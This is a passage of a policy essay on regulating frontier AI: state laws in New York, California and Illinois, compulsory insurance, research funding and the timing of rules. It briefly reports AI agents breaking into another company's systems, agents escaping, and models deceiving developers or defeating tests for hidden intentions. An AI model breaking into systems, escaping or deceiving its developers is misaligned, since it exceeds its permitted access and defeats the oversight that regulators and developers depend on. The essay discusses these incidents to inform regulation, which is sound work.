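As written, New York's law is slightly stricter than California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each risk, while a Californian framework describes how the developer "approaches" it. Large developers must also register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, though the fine for failing to register is only $1,000 a day. They share the cost of the office that oversees them, which gives it a steadier income than an annual grant from legislators would.

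New York has begun preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. It opened registration in November, and the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the law's categories of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or harm from a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers models that deceive their developer in a way that clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. Because lawmakers narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, companies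 can keep many near misses private, although these are often the most useful incidents to study.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in. The request is some evidence that companies' views of regulation can change quickly after a failure, but it doesn't show that every company would accept the same rules, or that OpenAI would accept all the rules its critics want.

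Illinois has gone furthest on audits. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the American law firm DWT, describes a state law that requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from January 2028. The law also sets standards for auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and requires a published report. In December 2026, PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported a proposal to station independent auditors inside the companies, where they would have a much better view of rushed decisions than they would on a yearly visit.

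### When compulsory insurance reduces harm

An insurance policy can make a company less careful because somebody else pays for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. But an insurer that expects to pay for accidents has reasons to prevent them. It can inspect the company, charge more for dangerous practices, make the company pay part of each loss, or refuse to insure it. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company that did not fund his paper, asks when these precautions outweigh the moral hazard.

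Trout argues that insurance can improve safety more where companies would otherwise be too careless, for instance because they cannot pay for a disaster, expect a government bailout, or are overconfident. It adds little where customers already punish bad products. He says that whether insurers use their influence depends on the risk, the customer and the market. He cites past cases in which insurers audited companies and paid for safety research, and others in which they underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking.

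He therefore favours a narrow mandate that covers only catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies tend to exclude, and leads the few major developers to share one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). He opposes a broad mandate that lets developers buy any policy from anyone. The narrow mandate would also bar "pure captives", insurers owned by the one company they insure, because a developer that insures itself this way has not passed the risk to anyone with a reason to inspect it.

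The five-company example shows why a shared insurer might also fund research. Suppose again that R million dollars of research gives the public 150·ln(R) million dollars in benefits, all from avoided damage, and that the companies are fully liable for that damage. If one commercial insurer covers all of it and keeps the savings from fewer claims, it will spend $150 million on research. If two insurers each cover half, each gains only 75·ln(R), and they free-ride on each other, so together they spend only $75 million. A mutual insurer covering all five companies would also count the companies' own gains of 50·ln(R) and spend $200 million, the best amount for society.

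A real mutual would do less. Its members would choose low coverage limits if the law let them, and they might resist research that could raise their premiums. The insurer would have no history of AI catastrophes to base prices on. It could use expert estimates and near misses, but experts may disagree by a factor of a hundred. Competition law would need to permit a single insurer for a whole industry, and a government would have to stop the insurer from using its power to keep new developers out.

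Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argued in 2025 that cybersecurity's record shows the limits of controlling AI through liability and insurance. Trout's conditions partly answer that criticism, since they rule out an ordinary competitive market of small policies. But they also make his plan harder to carry out, and he does not expect it to happen without a mandate.

### Rules that need research, and research that needs rules

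A rule can create customers for a safety method that nobody would otherwise buy. An early version of SB 53 required audits starting in 2030, a delay that the California Assembly said would give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. If lawmakers hadn't later removed the requirement, start-ups could have hired and trained auditors, expecting to have clients. Illinois lawmakers passed their audit requirement about 18 months before it takes effect, which may encourage the same preparation on a smaller scale. A government can also create demand by promising to buy a safety product, but then it pays for the product itself, whereas companies pay for required audits.

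Rules also depend on research. A legislature can order developers to test for hidden intentions, but the order will have little effect until a reliable test exists. If the available tests are poor, companies will pass them and the public will learn nothing. The European Code lets a company do without an outside evaluator if it cannot find one with adequate expertise. Public grants to train evaluators would make that exemption harder to use, which would tighten the rule without amending it.

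New York is trying to develop rules and research together. On the day it opened registration under the RAISE Act, it launched a research centre with more than 80 scientists, who will test frontier models and companies' safety frameworks, according to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). The state office would benefit from evidence that a common safeguard fails, because it can add some reporting requirements without asking the legislature. But the centre needs access to the models, and the RAISE Act does not require companies to provide it.

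A law can also require companies to fund research themselves. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on bills introduced on 7 December, reports that California's proposed SB 27 would set minimum spending on safety and security and limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. In the five-company example, requiring each company to spend $40 million on published research would produce the ideal $200 million without public money. Without a duty to publish, the companies might all pay for the same $40 million of work. A spending requirement would also give companies the same incentive as a generous tax credit to relabel other spending as safety research.

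### The threat of a law

A government can benefit from a law before passing it. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), the economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled a regulator and a polluter who negotiate while the legislature considers a law. The polluter has a reason to agree because the law might cost it more if the talks fail. They found the agreement could be better or worse for the environment than legislation, depending on the strength of the threat, each side's bargaining power and the cost of raising public money.

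A company will agree to more voluntary safety work when a binding law is more likely to pass. Suppose a law would require 100 units of safety work at $1.25 million each, while a more flexible voluntary agreement would lower the cost to $1 million each. If the law has a 40 per cent chance of passing, refusing to agree costs the company an average of $50 million, so it will accept up to 50 units of voluntary work. The government can expect an average of 40 units if it waits for the law, so the two sides settle on between 40 and 50. If the law has an 80 per cent chance, they settle on between 80 and 100.

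The White House is considering whether to give its accord legal force, which keeps some threat of binding rules over companies. But it has also tried to weaken the threat from state laws. According to CSIS, an executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and recommendations in March 2026 called for a federal law that would override them. If Congress overrode the state laws and replaced them with only light duties, companies would have less reason to make costly promises.

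The model also assumes that companies keep their agreements. But a legislature may lose interest as soon as companies sign, and a company can then break its promise with few consequences. A law with a delayed start would be a more durable threat. For example, Congress could require companies to hold back models with serious faults, but suspend the requirement for as long as independent auditors found that companies were holding them back voluntarily.

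### The case against early rules

Opponents of early regulation worry that legislators will write today's mistakes into law. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Lawfare lists the bill's main requirements as outside audits, a way to shut models down, and liability for catastrophic harm. Newsom objected that the bill applied only to large, expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

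The successor laws have the same weakness. Computing power is easy to measure in advance, but it is a poor guide to danger if developers learn to build capable models with less of it. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, listed only three models above the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen more above the European one, according to CSIS. Epoch's figures are estimates, and regulators may know of other models. The European AI Office can on its own extend the strictest duties to a smaller model, whereas California's legislature would have to change the definition to do the same.

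Compliance also costs small companies proportionately more. A safety team that costs $5 million a year takes 1 per cent of revenue at a company with $500 million, but only 0.01 per cent at one with $50 billion. R Street's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns of heavy compliance costs and of reports that reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses. The state laws partly address these concerns by letting companies redact sensitive information and exempting smaller developers from most duties. The exemption protects competition, but careful deployment depends heavily on the least careful developer, which may be small enough to be exempt.

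Foreign developers are a harder problem. Suppose company A faces a large penalty for rushing and its foreign rival B does not. In the prisoner's dilemma, A is careful and gets 1, while B rushes and gets 4. Without the law, both would rush and get 2. The public is probably somewhat safer with only one company rushing, but A has good reason to complain to its government. A country can reduce this disadvantage by applying its rules to every company that sells there, as the European Union does. New York's law covers models that operate in the state, wherever their developers are based. Neither the European Union nor New York can easily control a model whose weights anyone can download, and a foreign developer with no customers in a market loses nothing by ignoring that market's rules.

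### Research first or rules first

Supporters of "research first, rules later" think a few more years of study would produce better laws. California tried a short version of this. After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53 followed within months. It had much more support than SB 1047, but it dropped the earlier bill's compulsory audits and most of its penalties for causing harm.

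Legislators who wait for proof of a danger may be waiting for documents that only a law would produce, because companies hold much of the evidence. Companies know how often their agents escape, for example, and have reasons not to publish it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, calls the choice between acting too early and too late an "evidence dilemma" and presents SB 53 partly as a way to collect evidence for later rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, also calls compulsory transparency the right starting point, because technology changes too fast for detailed instructions.

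Legislation is slow as well. About 15 months passed between the veto of SB 1047 and the day SB 53 took effect. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year and a half after the legislature passed it in June 2025. If governments start writing a law only when the research is ready, they add that delay to the time the research took.

One weakness of passing rules now and revising them later is that legislators may never revise them. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend new definitions every year from 2027. But FPF's *California's SB 53* notes that the final law leaves any change to the legislature, while an earlier draft would have let the attorney general change the definitions directly. New York gave its office more freedom. An agency that can change rules itself can correct an error in months, but it can also add burdens that no elected legislator has approved.

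Whether a rule should wait for more research depends on the rule. Duties to report near misses, publish a safety framework and give an auditor access need little settled science, and delaying them deprives researchers of evidence. A duty to use a particular test for deception should wait until independent teams have shown that the test works on models that try to defeat it. Until then, a law can require developers to explain which method they use and why, and let a regulator reject an explanation that the evidence no longer supports.
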